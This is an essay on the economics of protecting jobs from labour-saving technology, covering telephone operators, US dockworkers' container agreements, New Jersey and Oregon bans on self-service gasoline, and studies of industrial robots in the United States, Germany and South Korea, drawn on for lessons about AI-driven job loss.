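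Feigenbaum and Gross give reasons why the operators' case might instead be harsher than what workers face today. Mechanical switching only replaced labour, whereas AI can also help people do their jobs. Mechanical switching also eliminated local operators' jobs more abruptly than most threatened occupations are likely to disappear. Feigenbaum and Gross made this judgement about speed in early 2024, and it is less certain now that AI systems can complete much longer tasks.

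Operators also left their jobs far more often than most professionals do, partly because many women of the time stopped working when they married or had children. Employers can absorb much less of a sudden cut through attrition in an occupation whose members expect to stay for thirty years. Other workers may not recover as the entrants did, because young white women could take office jobs that employers often closed to others. Comparing cities can also miss changes that affected the whole country, which matter more for a technology that employers everywhere can adopt at once.

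## Dockworkers and shipping containers on two American coasts

Unlike AT&T, which could replace its operators without their consent, shipping companies had to bargain with dockworkers, whose unions could close the ports of a whole coast. Until the 1960s, gangs of dockworkers, called longshoremen in the United States, moved most general cargo in small loads or by hand. Workers can pack a shipping container, a standard metal box, far inland, and a crane can lift it aboard in one piece, so a ship needs much less labour in port. Container ships began sailing from Newark, New Jersey, in 1956 and reached the Pacific coast in 1958.

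The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) represented dockworkers on the Pacific coast, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represented those from Maine to Texas. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012) reports that the ILWU accepted new machinery in return for money and security, while the ILA resisted it and later won a guaranteed income.

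### The Pacific agreement of 1960

In October 1960 the ILWU signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for the employers. Older rules had limited the size of each load, fixed the size of gangs and required longshoremen to handle some cargo more than once. The agreement let employers change their methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. If the union objected to the number of workers on a new machine, the employer could use its own number until the dispute was settled.

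In return, the employers put $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of the money would guarantee a weekly income if machines, rather than a slump in trade, reduced the men's hours. The rest would pay for retirement and other benefits. The union and the employers could also jointly order older men to retire early. The employers' liability was capped, so if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.

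The fund covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition". At Pacific ports, fully registered, or Class A, men had the most secure position. Class B men had limited registration and hoped for promotion, and employers hired unregistered casuals when they needed extra workers. Class B men, casuals and anyone who joined the industry later had no claim on the fund, so the number of people covered could only fall, which made the promise cheaper every year.

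Even among registered men, the gains were uneven. The union's hiring halls had kept earnings roughly equal by giving jobs first to the men who had worked least. According to FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, an account critical of the union's leaders, those leaders let employers hire skilled machine operators full time. These "steady men" worked long hours for high pay.

The negotiators of the 1960 agreement did not discuss containers, because these still seemed a specialised technology for domestic routes, according to *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021). Containers spread through foreign trade only after the agreement expired in 1966. In July 1971, when the next contract ended, about 15,000 ILWU members went on strike. They stayed out for a total of 134 days, the longest longshore strike in American history up to then, according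 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers* (1974).

The settlement guaranteed eligible Class A workers 36 hours' pay a week and Class B workers 18, with the employers' cost capped at $5.2 million a year. To help fund the guarantee, employers agreed to a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months. In 1973 the employers promised to shrink the registered workforce only by attrition, unless the union agreed otherwise.

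The pay guarantee still exists and now covers a 40-hour week for qualifying Class A workers. By the 1990s it mostly supported people in small ports that had lost their trade. The *PMA Annual Report 1996* lists 13 longshoremen at Port Gamble, Washington, who averaged only 799 paid hours that year. The guarantee supplied 43.5% of their earnings and helped bring their average income to almost $55,000. In Los Angeles, where work was plentiful, longshoremen drew almost nothing from it. The guarantee replaced most of the income the Port Gamble men lost when work declined, though it may also have given them less reason to move to a busier port.

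### Resistance and guaranteed income in the East

In late 1958, ILA members in New York refused to handle containers packed by non-union workers away from the pier. They relented when employers promised that no jobs would be lost to containers during the current contract. A year later some 70,000 workers struck from Maine to Texas, partly over machinery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) describes the resulting contract, which kept gangs at their standard size and left payments for containers to further talks. The union had refused the employers' offer of 25 cents a ton for the right to change the gangs.

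Payments called container royalties began in 1960 at up to $1 a ton. The guaranteed annual income came later, taking effect in the South Atlantic ports in February 1973. Crenshaw, a lawyer for North Carolina's unemployment insurance agency, set out its terms in *Interpretation No. 248*. Anyone who had worked at least 700 hours in the previous contract year would get 1,000 hours of work or the equivalent pay. At the minimum rate of $5.55 an hour, that came to $5,550 a year.

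These payments lasted for decades. Bridgman finds that during the 1980s employers reduced or ended many of the benefits that compensated dockworkers for lost work. But according to Levinson, in 2005 a tax on containers was still funding payments to New York longshoremen whose jobs the technology had supposedly taken.

The royalties were meant to compensate dockworkers displaced by containers, but they have become ordinary pay for people who started on the docks long after containers arrived. Under the United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* (2024), which covers the Atlantic and Gulf ports until 2030, employers still pay the 1960 royalty and three later ones, plus two smaller charges. Together these come to about $5.60 per ton of containerised cargo that ILA members do not pack or unpack. The money pays for wage supplements, health care and other benefits.

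### Jobs and pay on both coasts

New York did not lag behind the Pacific ports in adopting containers, despite the ILA's resistance. Bridgman's figures show the container share of New York's general cargo rising from 14% in 1967 to 31% in 1970. On the Pacific coast, the share rose from 17% in 1969 to 37% in 1973. New York was by far the larger port and had the first container service, so this is not a controlled comparison, but there is no sign that resistance delayed adoption.

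Both coasts lost a large part of their dock workforce. The Port of New York and New Jersey had 35,000 longshoremen in the 1950s. The news site Capital & Main reports that it later had 3,500, who handled much more cargo. The number of strikers at Atlantic and Gulf ports fell from about 70,000 in 1959 to roughly 45,000 in 1971.

The Pacific figures below come mainly from the employers' annual reports, including the *PMA Annual Report 1997*, *PMA Annual Report 1999*, *PMA Annual Report 2002* and *2025 PMA Annual Report*. The 1971 figure is the number of ILWU strikers. Pay is the average for fully registered longshore workers with at least 2,000 paid hours, not adjusted for inflation. A TEU is the capacity of one 20-foot container.

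| Year | Registered workers | Hours paid | Cargo | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | about 15,000 | – | – | – |
| 1990 | 9,072 | – | – | $70,014 |
| 1994 | 7,789 | – | – | – |
| 1996 | 8,410 | 18.1m | – | $90,545 |
| 1999 | 9,619 | 22.0m | 239.5m tons (9.2m TEU) | $101,554 |
| 2002 | 10,319 | – | 263.0m tons (10.8m TEU) | $107,781 |
| 2025 | 15,759 | – | 16.8m TEU | $236,271 |

The Pacific dock workforce fell by about half and then doubled, so whether the container appears to have destroyed jobs there depends on the end year chosen. Trade with Asia grew enough to bring the jobs back, much as demand for cheap cloth once kept American textile workers employed. By then, though, more than two decades had passed, and the new jobs went mostly to different people.

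Headcount also overstates the loss of work after the early 1970s. A 1996 issue of the employers' bulletin, *PMA Update*, reports that total hours had stayed about level for 23 years. Over the same period, output rose from about 2 tons per hour to more than 9, on a measure that gives little weight to bulk cargo such as grain. There were a third fewer registered workers, so each worked many more hours.

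The arrangement that gave registered workers secure jobs and rising pay made it harder for newcomers to get in. In 1994, when the workforce was at its smallest, only 337 of the 7,789 registered workers were in Class B, the grade at which newcomers join. When Northern California needed more casuals, the lowest grade of worker, in 1996, the union and the employers drew 400 names at random.

Resistance and cooperation both probably changed dockworkers' compensation but left the number of jobs much as it would have been. Dockworkers on both coasts ended up with a guaranteed income, and for about a decade they captured much of the savings from containers. Bridgman finds that labour costs per ton hardly fell at first in New York and rose on the Pacific coast, because higher benefits offset the savings on wages. Freight rates for US imports stayed flat from 1967 to 1972, when containers were taking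 over. Customers helped pay for the settlement because shipping took longer to get cheaper.

A buyout of this kind has a clear advantage over a ban because it keeps the savings from the machines. The Pacific employers used the new methods from the start and shared the savings, so most of the cost was a transfer from one group to another. The guarantees still reduced output wherever they kept people waiting for dock work when they could have taken another job.

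### The 2024–2030 contract

The current East Coast contract comes much closer to restricting adoption. It forbids employers to build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to move containers. That clause is narrow by itself, because the contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", which would allow a terminal where one person supervises a dozen cranes. Other clauses are more restrictive. They bar employers from using remotely operated cranes to load or unload ships. They allow new cranes that stack containers in the yard to run by remote control, but require a separate operator for each one whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

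For most other technology, the contract requires the employer to notify a joint committee before buying the equipment. The employer then has 120 days to agree on staffing with the local union. If they fail, the dispute goes to the committee and finally to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The employer cannot put the technology into regular use until this process ends, whereas in 1960 the Pacific employers could install a machine before settling any dispute over it. An employer that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may stop work.

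The contract also protects office work. Employers may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical functions, such as recording containers and planning where they go on a ship. Clerks must visually check every container as it enters or leaves through the gate, even though software can read its number.

Experienced workers again do better than new hires. Their basic pay rises from $45 an hour in the contract's first year to $63 in its last. New hires start at $27, or $30 from October 2026, and need four years of at least 800 hours each to reach the top rate. They started on 60% of an experienced worker's wage in 2024 and will start on less than half in 2029.

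### What automated terminals have done to jobs

CBS News counts three fully automated terminals in the US, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where the ILWU had long since conceded the employers' right to use machines. A report promoted by the employers' association, Nacht and Henry (2022), found that paid hours rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021 at two automated terminals, against 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. A union-commissioned study by the Economic Roundtable, which SupplyChainBrain summarises, concluded that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs.

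Both findings could be true. According to Nacht and Henry, the automated terminals more than doubled the number of containers they handled, so the labour per container fell by at least a third. Hours rose only because the terminals handled so much more cargo. A union official quoted in gCaptain's *West Coast Port Employers Laud Automation Ahead of Labor Talks* argued that the extra cargo had come from neighbouring terminals and that their workers lost out. Hours at those other terminals also rose, but the period included the pandemic import boom, and they might have risen more if the terminals had kept that cargo.

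*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, found no available data on the effects of port automation and too few published studies to support broad conclusions. GAO relied on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. A few reported fewer jobs, particularly at terminal gates, while others had kept their staff or needed more people as they expanded. Most thought automation could increase a terminal's capacity, but two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years.

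Automated cargo equipment looks like a "so-so" technology, one that saves little. Some operators told GAO that it could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would need replacing. Staffing rules lengthen that period, because an employer that must keep an operator for each crane saves little on wages. But union contracts are only one reason American ports automate less than the large foreign ports GAO studied. Most American ports also handle too few containers to justify the investment. Where low volume is the obstacle, the East Coast ban gives up little output and protects few jobs that were in immediate danger.

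Employers warn that cargo will go elsewhere. The Pacific Maritime Association says that the share of Asian imports handled by Los Angeles and Long Beach fell from about 55% in the early 2000s to less than 40%. But some of that trade went to Atlantic and Gulf ports, which work under the stricter contract, so slow automation can hardly be the main reason for that shift.

### Bargaining power

Few office workers could negotiate terms like these. As Capital & Main points out, dockworkers are few, skilled and strongly unionised, and their work can't be moved to another country. An importer in Chicago needs an American port, but may be able to buy bookkeeping from anywhere. The Pacific employers paid in 1960 because the union agreed to give up work rules that kept their costs high. An office worker whose employer can already install any software it likes has no similar concession to offer.

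A 2012 strike by port clerks in Southern California supports this. Only a few hundred clerks went on strike, but they disrupted about $1 billion of trade a day because thousands of dockworkers refused to cross their picket lines. The clerks did ordinary computer work in air-conditioned offices, and without the dockworkers' support the shipping companies could largely have ignored them.

Even dockworkers had less power than the objection implies. The 1971–72 strike prompted Congress to pass a law imposing arbitration, and a federal board controlling wages during that period's inflation cut the first raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. The union's gains depended on law as well as strikes, and a government could give other workers a similar claim without their having to close a port.

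The funding is harder to copy. Employers on both coasts negotiated through associations, so a worker's guarantee did not depend on any one company, and a charge per ton was easy to collect because the cargo had to cross a pier. Companies that replace office staff with AI have no common register of workers and no unit like the ton on which to base a charge. For a buyout of an office occupation, someone would have to decide who belongs to the occupation and collect the money from firms that could avoid the charge by buying the same service abroad.

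## Bans on self-service gasoline in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey has required paid attendants to pump gasoline since 1949. Oregon passed a similar law in 1951 and did not begin to relax it substantially until 2018. Both laws restricted self-service with no expiry date, and foreign suppliers could not get around them because drivers have to fill their tanks where they are. New Jersey still has thousands of attendants, although the occupation has nearly vanished from gas stations in most other states. These bans are the strongest candidate for a restriction that has protected jobs permanently.

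### Competitors and safety

In January 1949 Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and sold gasoline at 19 cents a gallon instead of 22. According to Islands' *Ever Wonder Why It's Illegal To Pump Your Own Gas*, rival owners tried to close him down by shooting at the station, and when that failed they turned to the legislature. Michigan Public (2022) reports that, by their trade association's own account, Reingold was taking all his competitors' customers and the association successfully lobbied for a ban. The governor signed it that June.

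The safety concern was at least partly real, though. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) accepts that pumps were riskier then and that the worry may have been justified. East Oregonian's *Q&A* (2023) lists several reasons Oregon's legislators had for the state's ban: the training needed to handle gasoline safely, the difficulty some elderly and disabled drivers would have, and employment.

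In 1968, 23 states banned self-service gasoline, according to *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000). By 1992, nearly 80% of the country's gasoline went through self-service pumps, and only New Jersey and Oregon still had statewide bans. New Jersey's ban shows that permanent protection is possible, but most of these bans did not last.

Oregon relaxed its ban in stages. From 2018, drivers could pump their own gasoline in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, though in some of them only at night. In 2023 the legislature extended self-service to the whole state. Under the current rules, as described in the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, stations in 20 rural counties may offer self-service at any hour. In the other 16 counties, which include Portland, stations may offer it at no more than half their pumps, must have an attendant on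 duty whenever it is available, and must charge the same price at self-service and attended pumps.

### What self-service did to employment

In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), the US Census Bureau economists Basker, Foster and Klimek measured how much labour self-service saves. They used returns from about 109,000 stations in the retail censuses of 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. The returns gave each station's total staff but not its number of attendants, so the economists estimated how employment varied with the gallons sold at full-service and self-service pumps, allowing for convenience stores, repair shops and other differences between stations.

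They found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants with full service and three without. Estimates of the reduction ranged from about a sixth to about a half, depending on the method. The reduction was modest partly because someone still had to take the money. Few stations had card readers at the pump before the mid-1990s, so self-service probably saves more labour today.

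Customers, not machines, took over the fourth attendant's work, in return for a lower price. Basker and colleagues point out that official productivity figures exaggerate the gain because they leave out customers' unpaid labour. Self-service therefore looks like another "so-so" technology.

Total employment at places selling gasoline in the United States rose from 721,000 in 1977 to 922,000 in 1997, even though their number fell from about 152,000 to 127,000. Stations grew larger, stayed open longer and replaced their repair shops with convenience stores. Attendants fell from about 46% of gas-station workers in 1979 to 27% in 1992, but in New Jersey and Oregon their share rose from 43% to 60%, based on a small sample.

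The bans clearly preserved attendants' jobs, but they may have limited other jobs at the same stations. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans slowed the spread of convenience stores. They also found that the bans did little to protect small stations, although protecting them was one of supporters' stated aims.

### What each job costs drivers

The best evidence on prices comes from Oregon's partial repeal. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo 2023) used daily station prices reported by users of a mobile app from 2016 to 2019 to compare counties that gained self-service in 2018 with larger counties that did not. Prices in the counties that gained self-service fell by 4.4 cents a gallon relative to the larger counties. That is close to Johnson and Romeo's estimate that the two states' bans had raised retail margins by 3 to 5 cents, although inflation would make their estimate larger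 in today's money.

Melo expects the effect in New Jersey to exceed 4.4 cents, because wages there are higher than in rural Oregon. The former head of New Jersey's trade association, which by then favoured repeal, put the likely saving at 15 cents or more. He offered no study to support that figure, so 15 cents serves here as an upper limit.

New Jersey's gasoline sales can be estimated from its fuel taxes. The New Jersey Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Gas Tax Rate Will Increase by 4.2 Cents* (2025) gives a revenue target of $2.115 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2026. *NJ Gas Tax to Increase by 4.2 Cents on Jan. 1*, from the state business association NJBIA, lists the new rates as 49.1 cents a gallon for gasoline and 56.1 cents for diesel. If the old rates applied for half the year and diesel makes up 15% of the fuel sold, drivers buy about 3.7 billion gallons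 of gasoline a year. With a diesel share of 10% or 20%, the estimate is about 4.0 or 3.5 billion.

The number of jobs preserved is harder to estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* counts 8,910 service attendants in New Jersey, 3.48 times as many as the state would have at the national average rate. At that rate it would have about 2,560, so the ban accounts for roughly 6,350 jobs. The category includes workers at repair shops, car dealers and marinas, but subtracting the number expected at the national rate removes most of them.

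The excess would rise to about 8,500 using the 2025 count of 11,050 attendants in America by Numbers' *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants Salary by State (2025)*, which republishes the Bureau's figures. Applying Basker and colleagues' ratio of one job per 700,000 gallons to the state's sales instead gives about 5,300.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline sold per year (gallons) | 3.5 billion | 3.7 billion | 4.0 billion |
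| Extra price per gallon | 3 cents | 4.4 cents | 15 cents |
| Yearly cost to drivers | $105 million | $163 million | $600 million |
| Attendant jobs preserved | 8,500 | 6,350 | 5,300 |
| **Yearly cost per job** | **$12,000** | **$26,000** | **$113,000** |

An attendant in New Jersey earned $16.04 an hour on average in May 2023, or $33,360 for a full-time year. Many probably work less than full time, since employees of American gas stations average about 32 hours a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gasoline Stations*. At those hours, an attendant would earn about $27,000 a year. On the central estimate, drivers pay about as much for each preserved job as the attendant earns.

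A separate calculation makes that plausible. At $27,000 each, 6,350 attendants cost $171 million a year in wages, or 4.6 cents per gallon sold. With the 2025 figures for jobs and pay, the wage bill is nearly 7 cents a gallon. A saving of 15 cents would be at least twice the attendants' wages, so the high estimate is hard to believe unless self-service also let stations cut other costs. The low estimate also looks doubtful, because stations would have to absorb more than half the wage bill. All three columns count only attendants, so if the ban also prevented some cashiers' jobs, the cost per job gained overall is higher.

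Drivers do get a service for the extra money. On a purchase of 10.5 gallons, the average in American surveys from the 1980s, 4.4 cents a gallon comes to 46 cents, and some people would gladly pay that to stay in the car in January. Drivers elsewhere who abandoned full service as soon as they had a choice were refusing a price well above the cost of providing it. Basker and colleagues estimate that stations in 1982 charged about 11 cents a gallon extra for full service, in 1992 dollars, while their figures imply that a self-service pump saved less than 2 cents a gallon in labour. The drivers' choice is therefore little evidence of what they would pay if every station had to provide full service.

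### A job without a ladder

The bans did not make attendants well paid. Attendants in New Jersey earned an average of $16.04 an hour, below the national average of $16.60 for the occupation, even though most things cost more than average in the state. Attendants in Oregon averaged $16.73, compared with $19.16 in neighboring Washington, which had no ban. Part of the gap may exist because many attendants in other states work for car dealers, which pay more than gas stations.

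Attendants also lacked the dockworkers' bargaining power. The bans required stations to hire attendants, but anyone could apply. The Oregon Employment Department's *Career Explorer* lists no educational requirement for the job and projects about 875 openings a year in an occupation of 6,157 people. With about one job in seven falling vacant each year, stations had little reason to raise pay for experience.

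The attendant's job also narrowed. In the early 1970s an attendant might check oil and belts, repair flat tyres and keep track of stock. Later cars needed less checking and had dashboard lights that showed when something was wrong. The ban preserved only the task of dispensing fuel. The Knee Regulatory Research Center describes the attendant's role under New Jersey law as pumping gasoline and preventing others from pumping it.

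Losing the job would probably cost most attendants much less than losing a trade costs a skilled worker. Gas stations in the United States employed 589,470 cashiers in 2025, at an average of $15.07 an hour, and only 18,880 attendants, at $15.96. An attendant who became a cashier at those wages would take a pay cut of about 6%. Even an attendant who lost a year's pay would lose it only once, while drivers pay a similar sum every year for each job preserved.

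Averages don't show the circumstances of individual workers like Bob Hall. Missoula Current's *Self-serve gas comes to Oregon's big cities* reports a 2023 interview with Hall, who was 74, had pumped gasoline for 55 years and had a disability that he thought would make another job hard to find. A state could protect workers in his position for far less than the cost of a universal ban, for example by guaranteeing the income of existing attendants. That guarantee would not help future applicants with few other options. For them, the ban has an advantage over the dockworkers' settlements because it keeps the job open to new workers as well as existing ones.

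### Oregon since the repeal

Before the 2023 law passed, a union representing attendants at grocery-store gas stations predicted job losses, as Convenience Store News reported. Supporters promised that the law would not reduce existing jobs. No published study appears to have tested either claim.

The raw count of attendants in Oregon rose slightly, from 5,950 in May 2023, just before the law took effect, to about 6,160 in 2024 and 6,270 in 2025. These figures don't settle whether the law reduced employment. The federal survey pools about three years of responses, so its 2025 figure still includes some from before the change. New Jersey's count rose by about a quarter over the same two years, so Oregon may have missed some growth. But New Jersey's counts are erratic. An earlier one by the Bureau of Labor Statistics had already put the state's total at 10,180.

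The law gives stations in the larger counties little reason to dismiss anyone. A station with one attendant on a shift must keep that attendant to open any pump. The rural counties are a slightly better test because they had self-service from 2018. In May 2023, nonmetropolitan eastern Oregon still had more than eight times the national concentration of attendants. That area does not match the exempt counties exactly, and stations whose shops were open still had to provide an attendant on request during the day. Even so, lifting the ban does not seem to have eliminated the occupation there within five years.

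### Why New Jersey's ban has lasted

Unlike the buyers of Wiltshire cloth, New Jersey drivers gain little by going elsewhere, because a trip to Pennsylvania or New York would cost more than the few cents saved. In fact, Fortune (2023) reports that gasoline was cheaper in New Jersey than in neighbouring states, and that many drivers from those states came in to buy it. The ban raised the price, but not enough to drive customers away.

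Every station in the state also faces the same rule, so none loses business by obeying it. A station that broke the rule would do so in public, at a fixed address, in front of its competitors. Enforcement therefore needs few officials. In Oregon only fire marshals could impose penalties, and Jefferson Public Radio (2023) counted fewer than three dozen of them statewide. Yet Basker and colleagues found that self-service's share was less than 5% in places with a ban, compared with 70% elsewhere. Software is much harder to confine. Italians, for example, got round a ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

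The cost is also small enough for voters to ignore. A driver who buys 656 gallons a year, the US average that Melo uses, pays about $29 extra, which doesn't appear on receipts. Many residents like the service, and bumper stickers read "Jersey Girls Don't Pump Gas". A repeal bill failed in 2015 because the president of the state senate opposed it. Legislators introduced others in 2022 and 2025.

A ban would be harder to sustain if the technology saved people far more money. If self-service had cut the price of gasoline by a dollar, drivers would have noticed, and those near the border would have left the state to fill up. A ban also depends on stations being able to find staff. Reason's *Oregon Partially Repeals Ban on Adults Fueling Their Own Cars* lists a severe labour shortage among the pressures that led Oregon's legislators to partially repeal the law. The law was meant partly to protect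 jobs, but by then employers were struggling to fill them.

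## Industrial robots in the United States, Germany and South Korea

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that can do factory work such as welding, painting, lifting or packing without an operator. Governments have rarely tried to keep robots out of factories, so most of the evidence comes from places that allowed them. American employers could install robots and dismiss workers largely as they liked, while German employers had to follow laws that protect existing staff. South Korea came closest to a restriction when it reduced a tax break for automation in 2018.

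### What one more robot did to an American town

The usual source of robot statistics, the International Federation of Robotics, counts robots by industry and country but not by town. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore estimated how exposed each part of the United States was from the industries it had. They used 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and followed them from 1990 to 2007. For each industry they calculated how many robots it had added per thousand workers, leaving out those it would have added simply by growing. The exposure of a zone is then a weighted average:

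exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × robots it added per thousand workers)

If carmakers employ a tenth of a zone's workers and have added 20 robots per thousand workers, while other local employers have added none, the zone's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers.

A link between exposure to robots and job losses would not prove that robots were the cause. American carmakers might have bought robots because they were already in trouble, and would have cut jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore looked at how many robots the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them. Better robots appeal to carmakers in every country, but trouble at American carmakers gives European factories no reason to buy them. The economists used only the part of American adoption that European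 adoption could predict.

This method can still mislead if something else hurt the same industries on both continents. The obvious candidate is Chinese competition, which the economists controlled for. They also found that the most exposed zones were not on a different trend before 1990.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's people in work by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77%, compared with zones that had no exposure. The national loss was smaller because robots in one zone make goods cheaper for buyers in other zones. Using a model of trade between zones to account for those gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the national share of people in work fell by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42%. Their 2017 working paper had given ranges of 0.18–0.34 points and 0.25–0.5%.

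The widely quoted figure of 3.3 workers replaced per robot, which appears in Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, comes from the national estimate. If 600 of every 1,000 people have jobs, one robot per thousand workers means 0.6 robots per 1,000 people. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate means two fewer of those people have jobs, and two divided by 0.6 is 3.3. The same calculation with the local estimate gives 6.5. The local figure rests more directly on data, while the national one also depends on how well the trade model captures the gains elsewhere.

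American industry added only about one robot per thousand workers in this period, so the effect on national employment was modest. Job losses were much heavier in places with many car plants.

### Germany's missing apprentices

German industry installed far more robots than American industry, going from about 2 per thousand workers in 1994 to 7.6 in 2014. If robots had reduced employment at the national rate estimated for the United States, that increase would have lowered the share of Germans in work by more than a percentage point. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar method, predicting German robot adoption from adoption in other European countries, and found no such fall. Exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs to make up for them. An early version of the study, *German Robots*, estimated that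 each robot had eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or some 275,000 in total, nearly a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period.

The economists also used social-security records to follow individual factory workers. Those already employed in industries that installed many robots were more likely to stay with their employer than similar workers elsewhere. *Adjusting to Robots*, the 2018 version by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, found that many of them changed occupation within the same plant. The 2021 version adds that the new jobs were generally better than the old ones. However, the 2018 version found that machine operators with mid-level qualifications lost earnings, while managers gained.

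Manufacturing employment shrank because plants hired fewer young people. This was attrition on a national scale, much like the 15-year decline in the hypothetical occupation. Young Germans partly adapted by going to university instead of taking vocational training. It is less clear how much they lost from the change, because a new service job offsets a lost factory job in the regional totals even if it went to someone else or paid less.

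### Labour law or exports?

German employment law is one possible explanation for the difference. Employees can elect a works council, which management must consult before every dismissal and which can negotiate compensation when a firm restructures. An employer choosing whom to make redundant must also consider age, length of service and dependants, which favours established staff. These rules often make it easier to retrain a welder for another job in the plant and not replace the next person who retires than to dismiss the welder. In the United States, by contrast, employers can dismiss most workers without giving a reason.

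These rules could explain why incumbents kept their jobs, but they explain total employment less well, because a works council at a car plant does not create jobs in business services. The rules may not be the only reason incumbents were spared, either. Autor and Dorn found that shrinking occupations in the United States also lost their young entrants first, without any comparable law.

The other explanation is Germany's mix of industries and its reliance on exports. German carmakers export a large share of their output, so a robot that cuts their costs can win them foreign customers. Some of the resulting job losses then occur at foreign competitors, and a study of German employment does not count them. Germany also builds robots and other factory machinery, so automation at home or abroad creates work for German manufacturers.

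In these years German manufacturers gained customers in Eastern Europe and China, while many American ones lost business to Chinese imports. Both studies adjust for trade, so their estimates should not count jobs lost to imports as jobs lost to robots. But trade may also have changed what employers did with the workers a robot replaced. A plant with plenty of orders can move a replaced welder to other work, which a plant that is losing orders may not be able to do.

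Comparing two countries that differ in law, industries and trade can't establish how much of the difference is due to each. The studies also cover different years. A better test would compare German plants in the same industry with and without works councils.

*The impact of robots on labor demand* used Korean job vacancies and found that, as in Germany, robots reduced local demand for labour in manufacturing and in routine jobs but not overall. This only partly helps to separate the effects of exports and employment protection, since South Korea resembles Germany in both. It exports cars and electronics, and its law restricts the dismissal of permanent staff. Most likely, exports and growing services did more to keep up the number of jobs, and employment protection did more to determine who went without one.

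### Why firms with robots can grow while jobs disappear

Studies of individual firms often seem to contradict the American results. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* cites research from France, the Netherlands, Spain and Denmark in which firms that automated also added workers. This may be partly because successful firms are the ones that can afford robots. Even if the robots caused the growth, these firms may have grown by taking business from competitors, as Restrepo warned.

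In a hypothetical industry, ten firms each employ 100 people and make 100 units. Five buy robots and need 30% fewer workers for each unit. They cut their prices, and their output rises by 60%, while the industry's total sales grow by only 10%.

| | Output before | Output after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms with robots | 500 | 800 | 500 | 560 |
| Five firms without | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
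| Whole industry | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 860 |

Employment rises by 12% at the firms with robots but falls by 14% across the industry. An economist who compared firms with and without robots would wrongly conclude that robots increased employment, because the workers they displaced had been at the firms without them. A study that compares local areas counts both groups of firms if they are in the same area, but it misses job losses at competitors further away. It also misses the gains to distant customers unless it uses a trade model like Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

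By the same arithmetic, a union that keeps robots out of one firm may make it one of the five that shrink, much as the croppers did with Yorkshire's small cloth finishers.

Firm studies from South Korea disagree about employment at firms with robots. A study for the Bank of Korea, described in The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, found that firms with robots had about 2% fewer workers than firms without. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that firms increased employment after adopting robots. They also found that output per worker rose with AI but not with robots. If that is right, many Korean robots were "so-so" technologies.

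### South Korea's "robot tax"

In August 2017 the South Korean government announced that it would reduce a tax credit that let companies deduct part of the price of automated equipment from their corporate tax bill. The measure got its lasting name from *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017), though it did not tax robots directly. From 2018 the deduction fell from 5% to 3% for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones. Small companies kept their 7%.

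The government was therefore still paying companies to automate, but less generously. A Korean-made robot cost about $22,000 on average, so the change added about $440 to its price. Braun (2026) explains in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* that a new government made the change mainly to tax large companies more and help small ones compete, rather than to protect jobs. It cut other tax breaks for large firms at the same time.

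The reduction was also brief. Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) reports that the government temporarily raised the credit again for investments made from January 2020. According to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*, a single credit for many kinds of investment replaced it in January 2021.

### Did it reduce the number of robots?

The most detailed causal study is Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, a later version of which appears in Braun's dissertation. It finds that after the change, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than they would have if their installations had changed as they did in the same industries in Japan. Within South Korea, installations fell most in industries where many firms had lost part of the credit.

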